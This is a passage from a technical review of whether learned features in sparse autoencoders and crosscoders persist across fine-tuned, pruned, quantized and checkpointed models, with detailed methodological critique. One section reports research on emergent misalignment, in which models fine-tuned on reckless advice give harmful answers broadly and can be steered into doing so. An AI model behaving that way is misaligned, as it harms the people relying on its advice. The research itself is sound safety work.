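Much of the gap between this 6% persistence rate and the 99.5% that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet may come from the dictionaries. Horn and Elliott didn't train a second dictionary on the unchanged base model, so they couldn't measure how many features would be lost just by retraining the dictionary. If only 30% of features would recur in a second dictionary for the same model, as in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, the 6% would be about a fifth of the features that could have been found again. This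 estimate is rough because the models, dictionaries and matching criteria all differ.

The two dictionaries were also trained on different text. The base model's dictionary used English and Python, and the Lua variant's added Lua. Peng and colleagues showed that changing the text can remove many matches even when the network stays the same. Horn and Elliott conclude that their features correlate less well than those of two similar models trained on identical data, which suggests that seeds aren't the whole explanation.

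Most of the features that Horn and Elliott could trace from the base through the Lua variant to the merged model were related to code. Of the features on this path, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked formatting such as indentation and line breaks. Punctuation occurs in stories, Python and Lua, so its share could be a sign that general features persist more often. Checking this would require knowing how common punctuation features were among the 94% that disappeared, but Horn and Elliott generated explanations only for the features in their diagram of persistence, which excludes those that were lost.

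A feature that fires on variable assignments shows why it's hard to predict persistence from a feature's use in fine-tuning. It had a close match in every model, with an average correlation of 0.85. To measure how specific each version was to the equals sign, Horn and Elliott calculated how much more likely that sign is when the feature is active, on a logarithmic scale. The base model's version scored 7.53, the TinyStories variant's 7.64 and the Lua variant's 6.58. The feature therefore changed less in the TinyStories variant, where it had no use, than in the Lua variant. This fits the earlier analysis of forgetting, in which features that are inactive on the new data receive no updates.

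The other feature fires on Python's error-handling clauses. Lua has no such clauses, so by the same reasoning this feature should have stayed intact in the Lua variant. But its closest match there had a correlation of only 0.41 and was seven times as active on other tokens. Training on Lua may have altered weights that the feature shared with others, or the new dictionary may have divided the activations differently.

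Horn and Elliott had nearly everything they needed to answer the question. They could have ranked the Lua variant's features by their effect on its loss and looked for each one in the TinyStories variant. Instead, they plotted how well automatic explanations predicted the Lua variant's features, separating those that survived the merger from those that didn't. This plot doesn't measure importance, since a feature can be easy to explain without being important.

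### Four variants with one shared dictionary

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) avoided the problem of retraining by using the same frozen dictionary throughout. The base was Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling external software tools. The first three variants each had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, while the tool-calling variant had only 50 and 13.

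For each variant, Chopra calculated the cosine between its activations and the base model's, then did the same for the feature strengths that the dictionary assigned to them. These are the results at the end of training, for the largest dictionary (262,144 features):

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 22 | Feature strengths, layer 7 | Feature strengths, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
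| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The introduction to the paper gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for logical inference at layer 22, without explaining the difference.

Chopra takes the lower cosines as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites a model's features while barely changing its activations. But at a cosine of 0.96, two vectors of equal length still differ by 28% of their length. The dictionary can also magnify a difference, because it subtracts a constant vector before computing feature strengths. Suppose an activation is 10v + u in the base model and 10v + u′ in the variant, where v, u and u′ are perpendicular and have length 1. The activations' cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the dictionary subtracts 10v, only u and u′ remain, and the cosine between the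 two sets of feature strengths can be zero. Both models may still have both features but use different ones on this token.

To find the features that each kind of fine-tuning disturbed, Chopra then identified the main directions in which a variant's activations had moved, shifted the base model's activations a typical distance along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. Some of these features had no obvious connection with the task. At layer 22, features related to code made up 5 of the 20 examined for mathematics, 4 of 10 for logical inference and 2 of 10 for refusing harmful requests. They made up 13 of 50 in the tool-calling variant, where code is relevant.

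These features could matter to many tasks, and so be likely both to reappear in siblings and to change. They could also often be close to the threshold for firing, so that a small change in almost any direction would turn them on or off. Chopra compared the directions of change with one another but not with random directions, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations. Chopra also doesn't report what share of the whole dictionary is code features.

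The samples are also smaller than they seem. Chopra kept the ten features that flipped most often for each unusually disruptive direction, so every ten features represent only one direction. This weakens a separate finding that safety training disturbs early layers more than late ones, which rests on 30 features at layer 7 against 10 at layer 22, or three directions against one.

All four variants used the same feature numbers, so it would have been easy to check whether the features that mattered most in one were active in the others. But Chopra compared each variant only with the base and grouped the disturbed features by topic, so two variants could both show disturbed code features without sharing any of them.

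### Following the most active feature

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, chose a feature by a measure of importance and tracked it across several variants of the same base model. They fine-tuned each of three instruction-tuned models with six methods that teach a model to give the answers people prefer. For each base model, they trained a dictionary and chose the feature with the highest mean activation on meaningful parts of the text as the "anchor". They then used the same dictionary to measure the anchor in all six variants.

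ORPO fine-tuning made the anchor, the most active feature, much weaker in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B but left it about as strong as before in SmolLM3 3B. Scores on a conversation benchmark followed the same pattern, falling from 6.33 to 2.12 for Llama and from 7.35 to 5.41 for Qwen, but only from 4.84 to 4.70 for SmolLM. The anchor therefore stayed strong in the variants that still worked well and weakened in the two that ORPO damaged. This might mean that a highly active feature will reappear unless fine-tuning damages the model, though one feature in each of three models is very little evidence.

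The paper also has no comparison group of less active features. Its dictionaries were trained on only 200,000 tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million was far too few for a reproducible dictionary of this type. The paper gives the dictionary size as 4,096, but all three anchors have higher numbers (15132, 6910 and 10154).

Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders to compare each variant with its base. Most features were shared under every method, and KTO and ORPO kept the most. KTO made it easier to read the preferred answer from the model's activations, while ORPO made it harder in Llama and Qwen. Two variants can therefore share most of their features with the base and still work very differently, because a shared feature may be weaker or point in a new direction.

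### Supervised and reinforcement-learning variants

A crosscoder trained on all the variants at once can show directly which features they share. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, built one for a base model and two variants, both trained on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised variant learned to reproduce worked solutions written by a stronger model. The reinforcement-learning variant wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct final answers. The main experiments used Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B as bases.

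With three decoders, the decoder-norm ratio becomes a share for each model:

sᵢᵐ = ‖dᵢᵐ‖ / (‖dᵢᴮᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dᵢˢᵁᴾ‖ + ‖dᵢᴿᴸ‖)

Here m is any one of the three models. A feature that all three use equally has a share of one third in each. A feature found only in the two variants would have a share of 0 in the base and ½ in each variant. Separate comparisons with the base can't reveal this pattern, because separately trained crosscoders number their features differently.

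The supervised variant had many more features of its own than the reinforcement-learning variant. In separate comparisons, each variant shared most features with the base. But supervised training produced a long tail of features with ratios above 0.8 and left a noticeable number that only the base model used, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast when they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

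They attribute the difference to the training method, since the base model and the problems were the same. However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was fifty times as high for supervised training (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁶), and the supervised variant was also trained to imitate another model's writing. Either of these could have changed more features. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can create false model-specific features.

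Shi and colleagues also tracked each variant's 50 most model-specific features at five points in training. The supervised variant's list settled early, while the reinforcement-learning variant's kept changing until near the end. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each point, so the overlap between lists is hard to interpret, given their own warning about feature numbers.

#### The generalization features

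The study comes closest to testing generality when it looks at subjects other than mathematics. After training on mathematics, the reinforcement-learning variant of Qwen2.5 scored 76.1% on a test of common-sense questions, close to the base model's 77.6%, while the supervised variant scored 30.1%. To find out what helps reinforcement learning generalize, Shi and colleagues collected questions from five non-mathematical tests that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning variant got right. They looked for features that were more active in that variant on those questions and kept only those that appeared for all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3 4B and 16 for Qwen2.5 7B.

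They then set these features to zero in the reinforcement-learning variant and, separately, to a high value in the base model. The table shows the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points. They did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | Ablated in RL variant, Qwen3 4B | Ablated in RL variant, Qwen2.5 7B | Amplified in base, Qwen3 4B | Amplified in base, Qwen2.5 7B |
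|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

At face value, these features are general, since they affect seven different tests and also work in the base model. That would make them good candidates to exist in any other model fine-tuned from that base.

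The numbers are less impressive because Shi and colleagues used only questions that the base model got wrong and the variant got right. Any disturbance could therefore only raise the base model's score and lower the variant's. If amplifying the features had merely made the base model guess at random, its score would have risen by about 25 points on a test with four options. Several of the gains are near or below that, although some are well above it. Shi and colleagues report no control in which they changed the same number of randomly chosen features.

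Another problem affects how they selected the features. To compare the models, they passed each one's activations through its own half of the crosscoder's encoder. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, show why this can go wrong for closely related models. Let W_A and W_B be the encoders for models A and B, and write them as ½S + E and ½S − E. During training, the crosscoder adds W_A·hᴬ and W_B·hᴮ. If the two activations are nearly identical, E cancels out, so training hardly affects it and it stays close to its random starting value. When a researcher reads each model separately, the difference between the two readings is

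½S(hᴬ − hᴮ) + E(hᴬ + hᴮ)

The first term is the difference between the models. The second is a factor mostly left over from random initialization, multiplied by the sum of two large, similar vectors. In Yu and colleagues' crosscoders, where the activations differed by only 7–12% of their length, the random part of a reading was as large as the meaningful part.

If the same thing happened in Shi and colleagues' crosscoders, some of their generalization features may reflect chance. This might also help explain why the features they found for different tests overlapped by over 80% in some cases, because E would be the same for every test.

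Even if the features are real, Shi and colleagues did not test them in the supervised variant. If amplifying them there had restored its common-sense score, the features would probably still have been present but inactive. If it had not, supervised training might have removed them or changed how later layers process them.

### When siblings change the same features

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem with the encoder by placing the same model's activations in both halves, so that E cancels. They used this to study on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. In three pairs of student and teacher, the student gained or lost no features that fired at least ten times in 3 million tokens. More than 98% of its frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%.

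One of their experiments compares two variants of Qwen3 1.7B, one produced by distillation and the other by a "warm-up", which was supervised training on the teacher's own answers. They measured the change in each feature's log firing rate in both variants, then fitted a line through the origin to predict the warm-up's changes from distillation's. The slope was 0.46, so the warm-up moved features about half as far as distillation did along the direction distillation took. When they replaced the warm-up's change with a random one of the same size, the slope was −0.03.

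They also ranked features by how much distillation changed their activity, then checked them in the warm-up variant. Of the 50 features whose activity distillation increased most, 88% also became more active in the warm-up variant. Of the 50 whose activity it decreased most, 92% also became less active. Agreement across all features is far from complete, since 56% of the warm-up's change (measured by squared length) was orthogonal to distillation's, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.66 between the two sets of changes.

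This ranking measures how much a feature changed rather than how important it is. The two variants also had the same teacher and trained on the same kind of mathematics problems, so it isn't surprising that they changed in similar ways. The warm-up variant didn't gain or lose any features either, so a ranking couldn't predict which ones would reappear. It is more useful to compare how much each variant uses a feature.

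Yu and colleagues tested that directly, comparing a student that went through distillation alone with one that had the warm-up first. They took the warm-up's changes in feature strength and added them to the first student's activations, without changing its weights. Its average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the other student's 21.9%. Subtracting the same changes from the other student lowered its score to 19.2%. When Yu and colleagues shuffled which feature got which change, neither effect appeared. The features therefore seem to have similar effects in both students, although the improvements are small and the confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Horn and Elliott, Chopra, and Shi and colleagues did not include a test of function like this.

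Yu and colleagues' result appears to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that supervised training creates many new features. Yu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their student imitated solutions from the same teacher that later distilled it, while Shi and colleagues' model imitated solutions from a separate, stronger model. But the two studies also used different crosscoders, and Yu and colleagues chose BatchTopK to avoid the errors caused by the L1 penalty. Neither study varied the source of the solutions and the crosscoder separately.

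*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning can change how much a feature matters without removing it. It compares two fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One was trained with a general penalty on change, and the other with a penalty on adding or removing features. The second kept more of the original features but concentrated activity in the ones relevant to the task. In one example, it corrected a mistake by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature and weakening, but not removing, a "schooner" feature. The penalty discouraged removing features, so the high overlap was expected, but the order of importance still changed.

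### Directions for a shared behaviour

The most striking agreement between separately fine-tuned variants involves emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied three published variants of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, which other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. A direction in their activations associated with misalignment had a similarity of 0.90 across variants, compared with 0.11 for an empirical baseline.

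The structure behind this agreement seems to predate fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the original model identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. In each of four subject areas, the main differences spanned four dimensions. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random ones would overlap by 0.0008 (4/5,120).

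Removing the corresponding subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The subspace therefore matters a great deal to this behaviour, and siblings reuse it. (Removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't specific to the broad misalignment.)

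This case is about as favourable as possible, because all three variants came from the same model, learned to give reckless advice and ended up misbehaving in the same way. We would expect a direction that drives the behaviour in one to be active in the others. Nadaf also worked with a single model and looked for a direction tied to a known behaviour, rather than taking whichever ranked highest in one variant.

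Suppose 10 of A's 50 most important features drive a behaviour it shares with B, and all 10 reappear in B. If the other 40 reappear at the same rate as the rest of the dictionary, 60%, then 34 of the top 50 reappear. That is 68%, only slightly above the base rate. A researcher who studied only the shared behaviour would find a rate of 100%.

High overlap doesn't prove importance either. In the original model, Nadaf built similar subspaces for writing style, such as formal versus casual, and they overlapped more across subjects than the reckless-versus-cautious ones (0.801 versus 0.513). Style looks much the same across subjects, so its direction is easy to find again regardless of how much it affects the model's answers.

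## Pruned networks and successive training checkpoints

Studies of fine-tuning rarely rank a model's features before its weights change and then count which ones survive, but studies of pruning, quantization and pretraining do. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, quantization rounds them to fewer bits, and pretraining keeps updating them from one saved checkpoint to the next. The results seem to conflict, because frequent features survive pruning and quantization less well than rare ones, while broad features survive pretraining far better than narrow ones.

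### Rare features survive pruning best

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) pruned three small language models in two ways, without retraining them afterwards. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products, so it can keep small weights whose inputs are typically large.

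They trained TopK dictionaries on the original and pruned versions of each model. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They sorted the original model's features into fifths by firing rate. The table shows six of their conditions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

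| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth surviving (%) | Most frequent fifth surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% of weights | 17.7, 20.9 | 95.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7, 2,583 | 77.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 410, 489 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 410, 2,359 | 26.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64, 333 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
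| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64, 34,020 | 65.2 | 0.6 |

The rank correlation between firing rate and survival was −1.0 in 11 of 17 conditions and −0.8 or lower in 15. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each correlation compares only five averages, one for each fifth of the features grouped by firing rate. Two of the 120 possible orders of five items give a perfect correlation, so the p-value for one is 2/120, or 0.017. Small differences can also produce a perfect correlation, as survival rates of 52%, 51%, 50%, 49% and 48% would give −1.0. The correlation also doesn't reflect variation within each fifth. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 24% of the rarest features disappeared and about 15% of the most frequent ones survived. The 17 conditions aren't independent tests, since each model's conditions start from the same original network.

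Borobia and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict survival from firing rate and the fraction of weights removed, with an AUROC of about 0.80. Some of that performance comes from the fraction removed, because heavier pruning destroys more features. The classifier also seems to have classified fifths of the features rather than single features. Its target was a survival rate above 0.5, and the three reported accuracies (69.5%, 76.8% and 83.2%) match 66, 73 and 79 correct answers out of 95, which would be 19 sets of five fifths.

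### Shared weights or a shared starting point

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features represent generic patterns, such as common syntax, and depend on weights that many other features also use. Pruning would then be likely to remove some of those weights. Rare features would depend on more specialised weights, which pruning is less likely to remove together. They didn't measure which weights each feature uses, so this remains a hypothesis.

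A higher firing rate still predicted lower survival in the classifier analysis with matching thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the result.

The dictionaries' starting points are a more serious problem. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model from different seeds, only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched, far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia 160M. Between an original model and a lightly pruned version, 50–80% usually matched. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that they are measuring pruning and not noise from dictionary training. But a pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself. They used seed 0 as the reference for every comparison between models, so both dictionaries probably started from the same random directions.

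A feature that training barely moves would then match its counterpart regardless of what the networks had learned. Suppose a feature starts in the same direction in two dictionaries, then drifts independently in each until its cosine with the starting direction is c. The cosine between the two final directions is about c², which exceeds 0.7 if c is at least 0.84. Rare features should drift least, because a TopK dictionary updates a feature's direction only on tokens where the feature is active. These dictionaries also trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens.

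There is independent evidence that dictionaries can work well without moving far from their random starting values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that decoder directions stay near these values during training. When they forced every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, the dictionaries explained only 6% less variance and remained about as easy to interpret. In synthetic data with a realistic spread of firing rates, TopK dictionaries recovered 43% of the true features and three other types recovered 7–9%, in each case mainly the most frequent ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) similarly argues that another type of dictionary looks stable across runs partly because every run starts from the same decoder directions.

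The perplexities in the table support this explanation. After pruning, one version of Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 34,020 and could barely predict text, yet 65% of its rarest features appeared intact. A shared starting point alone doesn't explain why heavier pruning leaves fewer matches, but heavier pruning also alters the activations more, which would push the second dictionary's features further from the first's. Borobia and colleagues trained at least three dictionaries per condition, so they could have separated the two effects by matching features between dictionaries trained with different seeds.

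They also found no link between survival and importance. They ablated the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the poorest, one at a time, and the average change in the model's predictions differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups. But the test seems to compare the unmodified model with one running on the dictionary's reconstruction minus a feature, so reconstruction error counts towards every feature's score. In the original Gemma 3, the two groups scored 0.695 and 0.696, as we would expect if nearly all of the change came from that error. They measured predictions only at the last token of each of 64 passages, and an average feature in this dictionary is active on fewer than one of those tokens.

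### The same pattern with a fixed dictionary

A frozen dictionary avoids the problem of the shared starting point. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied published dictionaries to Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding the models' weights from 16 bits to between 8 and 4. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity before rounding had a correlation above 0.9 with its activity on the same tokens afterward, and excluded features that fired on 0.1% of tokens or fewer.

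| Bits per weight | Surviving, Pythia 70M (%) | Surviving, Gemma 2 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| 7 | 86.3 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 62.4 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 38.0 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 12.4 |

Most features that failed at 6 bits still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded them without destroying them. More features survived at an earlier layer of Pythia (99.95% at 6 bits), presumably because rounding errors had passed through fewer layers.

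Frequent features again survived less often under both quantization and a matched amount of magnitude pruning. Dictionary training alone therefore does not explain the relationship that Borobia and colleagues found, although it may explain the size of that relationship in their study.

A feature's strength predicted survival much better than its rarity did. When Duan sorted features into quarters by their highest activation, survival at 6 bits rose from 13% in the lowest quarter to 96% in the highest for Pythia, and from 5% to 92% for Gemma. A classifier using four simple statistics reached an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma.

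Rarity had the largest weight in that classifier, but part of this is probably strength in disguise. A feature's mean activation M is its firing rate F multiplied by its average strength when active, A. Therefore

log A = log M − log F

The classifier gave positive weights to both log M and −log F. If two features have the same mean activation, the rarer one must fire more strongly.

A simple model shows why strength matters. Suppose a feature fires with strength a on a fraction F of tokens, and rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ whenever it fires. The correlation between its activity before and after is

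c = 1 / √(1 + σ² / (a²(1 − F)))

For a rare feature, 1 − F is close to 1, so the feature survives if the noise is less than about 0.48a. For a feature that fires on half of all tokens, the limit falls to 0.34a because its activity varies less relative to the noise. Very frequent features can therefore fail the test at the same noise level that rare ones survive. This explains failures only among the most frequent features, since the limit barely changes for firing rates below 10%.

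Quantization and pruning also damaged mostly the same features. The sets of features that failed under the two methods had a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with about 0.24 and 0.37 for random sets of the same sizes. The amount of damage to each feature had a rank correlation of 0.98 between methods in both models. Like sibling variants, the two compressed copies of a model come from the same weights, and the damage to a feature in one copy predicts the damage to it in the other very well. But neither method trains the model towards a new objective, so fine-tuning one copy on code and another on contracts could damage much less similar sets of features.

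### Broad features survive pretraining best

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found the opposite relationship during pretraining. They trained separate TopK dictionaries on four layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M at seven checkpoints, from the untrained network to the end of training at step 143,000. They matched features one to one between consecutive checkpoints, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 between their activity on 20,000 tokens. A feature present at step 1,000 counted as surviving if it could be matched at every later checkpoint through the final one.

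They sorted the features at step 1,000 into quarters by firing entropy, which is high when a feature's activity is spread across many tokens. In Pythia 160M, 43% of the top quarter survived, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In Pythia 410M, 38% and 0.4% survived. The gap is so large partly because it accumulates over five transitions. The Pythia 160M figures correspond to average survival rates of about 84% and 36% per transition.

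Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds and with dictionaries trained on more data. The number of persistent features (those present in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start) varied by at most 12% across seeds, and broad features always made up at least 70% of them. These checks support the link between breadth and persistence, but they don't test the survival rates.

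The survival rates are hard to reconcile with other numbers in the study, which makes the size of the result less believable than its direction. Pythia 160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, so 43% of the top quarter would be about 340 features. All of these should appear at every later checkpoint, but Stecher and colleagues count only 37 features that appear at all six checkpoints.

The method also favours features that fire on many tokens. It counts a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens, so a feature just above that limit is dropped if its firing rate dips slightly. Small errors also reduce the correlation more for features that fire rarely. If a new dictionary makes a feature fire on an extra 0.5% of tokens at its usual strength, the correlation falls to about 0.71 for a feature that originally fired on 0.5% of tokens, but only to 0.95 for one that fired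 on 5%.

#### Early activity as a predictor

A classifier that used only the features' activity at step 1,000 gives a fairer measure of prediction. It identified future persistent features with an AUROC of 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, and firing entropy was the strongest predictor. In Pythia 160M, 37 features persisted, but only 4 of them were among the 37 that the classifier ranked most likely to persist. That hit rate is about nine times the base rate, though the classifier still predicts individual features poorly.

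Removing the persistent features together hurts the final model's performance. Ablating all 51 in Pythia 160M raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for 49 similarly broad features that hadn't persisted, although the confidence intervals overlapped. In Pythia 410M, the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, and the intervals didn't overlap. Almost all of the effect in the smaller model came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Ablating features one at a time showed no difference between broad and narrow ones. Stecher and colleagues measured these effects after the features had persisted, so the results don't show that early importance predicts survival.

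A feature's importance can nearly disappear and then return during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a crosscoder on three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the correct verb form, and divided each feature's total effect among the checkpoints. For a feature that detects "man", 52% of the effect was at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion.

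### Why the relationship changes direction

The two studies disagree partly because they define survival differently. Borobia and colleagues compared the directions of features in their pruning study, while Stecher and colleagues compared the activity of features across checkpoints. At step 1,000, the persistent features in the checkpoint study already fired in nearly their final pattern, but their decoder directions were still almost unrelated to their final ones. Many of these features would have counted as lost under the pruning study's criterion.

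| Change to the network | Criterion | Frequent or broad features | Strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, new dictionaries | Direction | Survive less often | Not tested |
| Quantization, frozen dictionary | Activity | Survive less often | Survive more often |
| Pretraining, new dictionaries | Activity | Survive more often | Persist more often |

This can't be the whole explanation, because the quantization study also compared activity and still found that frequent features survived less often. The studies also cover different firing rates. An average feature in the pruning study fires on 0.3–0.7% of tokens, so many of its rare features would fall below the checkpoint study's limit of 0.5%. But their results conflict even for features above that limit.

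The most important difference is probably how the weights change. Pruning and quantization introduce errors that no later training corrects. During pretraining, the network keeps learning from the same kind of text, and frequent updates preserve or improve a broad feature that remains useful. Stecher and colleagues propose a similar explanation but didn't test it.

When the training data changes, frequent updates can instead damage features. Masip and colleagues tested this by training their simplified model on five tasks in turn. The model forgot much more when every task activated all the features, though each was useful in only one task, than when each task activated its own features. The features also faded and overlapped more. Giving the model more outputs worsened the damage because it left fewer directions that no output read. In their image network, rebuilding the classifier around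 the features' new vectors restored performance on only one old task, the first, which shared features with the second. Most of the damage therefore seemed to be in the features themselves.

These results suggest that firing rate has no fixed relationship with survival under fine-tuning. Two features with the same firing rate in the base model could fare differently if only one is still useful on the new data. Lim and colleagues found that firing rate only weakly predicts which features recur across dictionary seeds, even when the network doesn't change. In crosscoders, the high firing rates of model-specific features were mostly an artefact of training.

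A feature's strength when active is a more consistent predictor than its frequency. It predicts survival under quantization, persistence during pretraining and recurrence across seeds, in the same direction each time. Strength may therefore be better than frequency for predicting which features two fine-tuned variants share, although a strong feature does not necessarily have much effect on the model's output.

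## Networks trained independently of one another

Networks trained from different random weights inherit nothing from each other, so each had to learn any feature they share. The clearest claim that importance and universality go together comes from such networks. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on three image networks in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* and concluded that the most important features are also highly universal.

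### One dictionary for three image networks

The three networks had learned from different tasks. DinoV2 trained on unlabelled photographs, SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a vision transformer (ViT) learned to sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Thasarathan and colleagues gave each network its own encoder and decoder but a common list of 6,144 features. At each training step they picked one network, i, at random, computed feature strengths from its activations, and used them to rebuild the activations of all three networks on the same images. The loss was

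L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Here A⁽ʲ⁾ denotes the activations of network j, Z⁽ⁱ⁾ the feature strengths computed from network i, and D⁽ʲ⁾ the decoder directions for network j. A crosscoder computes one strength per feature from all its models together. This dictionary computes a separate strength from each network, so a researcher can check whether a feature fires in one network but not another.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured importance by a feature's energy, the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction:

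Energy(k) = ‖mean(Zₖ) · Dₖ‖²

This is the square of mean activation multiplied by decoder length, so it doesn't involve the network's output.

They measured universality in two ways. Firing entropy compares how often a feature fires in each of the M networks. If pₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is network i's share of all the times feature k fires, then

FEₖ = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ log pₖ⁽ⁱ⁾

The score is 1 for a feature that fires equally often in all three networks and 0 for one that fires in a single network. A feature that fires equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The measured scores had one peak at 1, with more than 1,000 features, and another near 0.6. Few features scored below 0.2. Those that fired only in DinoV2 included features for converging perspective lines, and one SigLIP feature responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star".

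Firing entropy can't tell whether a feature fires on the same things. A feature that fired on dogs in one network and equally often on cars in the others would still score 1. The second measure therefore counts co-fires, the image patches x on which the feature's strength exceeds a threshold τ in every network:

Cₖ = {x : minᵢ Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) > τ}

Dividing the number of co-fires by the number of times the feature fires in network i gives the co-fire proportion:

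CFPₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = |Cₖ| / |Fₖ⁽ⁱ⁾|

This proportion was 50–80% for roughly the 100 features with the most energy, and it fell gradually further down the ranking. It averaged 27% for DinoV2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

The number of co-fires had a correlation of 0.63 with energy across all features. Among features with at least 1,000 co-fires it was 0.89.

### How much of the correlation is frequency

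The two correlations appear to use the number of co-fires, not the proportion, and firing more often raises both a feature's co-fires and its energy. Suppose two features have the same strength of 2 when active and a decoder length of 1, and half of each feature's firings are co-fires. One fires on 10% of 100,000 patches and the other on 1%. The first has 5,000 co-fires and an energy of 0.04, while the second has 500 co-fires and an energy of 0.0004. The feature with more energy has ten times as many co-fires, although the two are equally universal.

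The decline in the co-fire proportion is better evidence, because dividing by the number of firings removes most of this effect. Chance doesn't explain the decline unless the features are extremely common. If a feature fired independently on a fraction F of patches in each network, its co-fire proportion would be F², or 1% for a feature that fires on a tenth of all patches. The TopK rule may explain more, because a strong feature can lose some strength from one network to the next and still be among the K strongest, while a feature near the cut-off drops out. Strong features would then co-fire more reliably even if the networks shared weak ones to the same degree.

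Joint training also favours features that all the networks share, as a crosscoder does, which Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge. The joint dictionary explained 61% of the variance in SigLIP and 59% in the ViT, compared with about 70% for dictionaries trained separately on each. The difference of about ten percentage points could come partly from features that matter a great deal to one network and don't exist in the others. Such features would weaken the correlation, but the joint dictionary wouldn't contain them.

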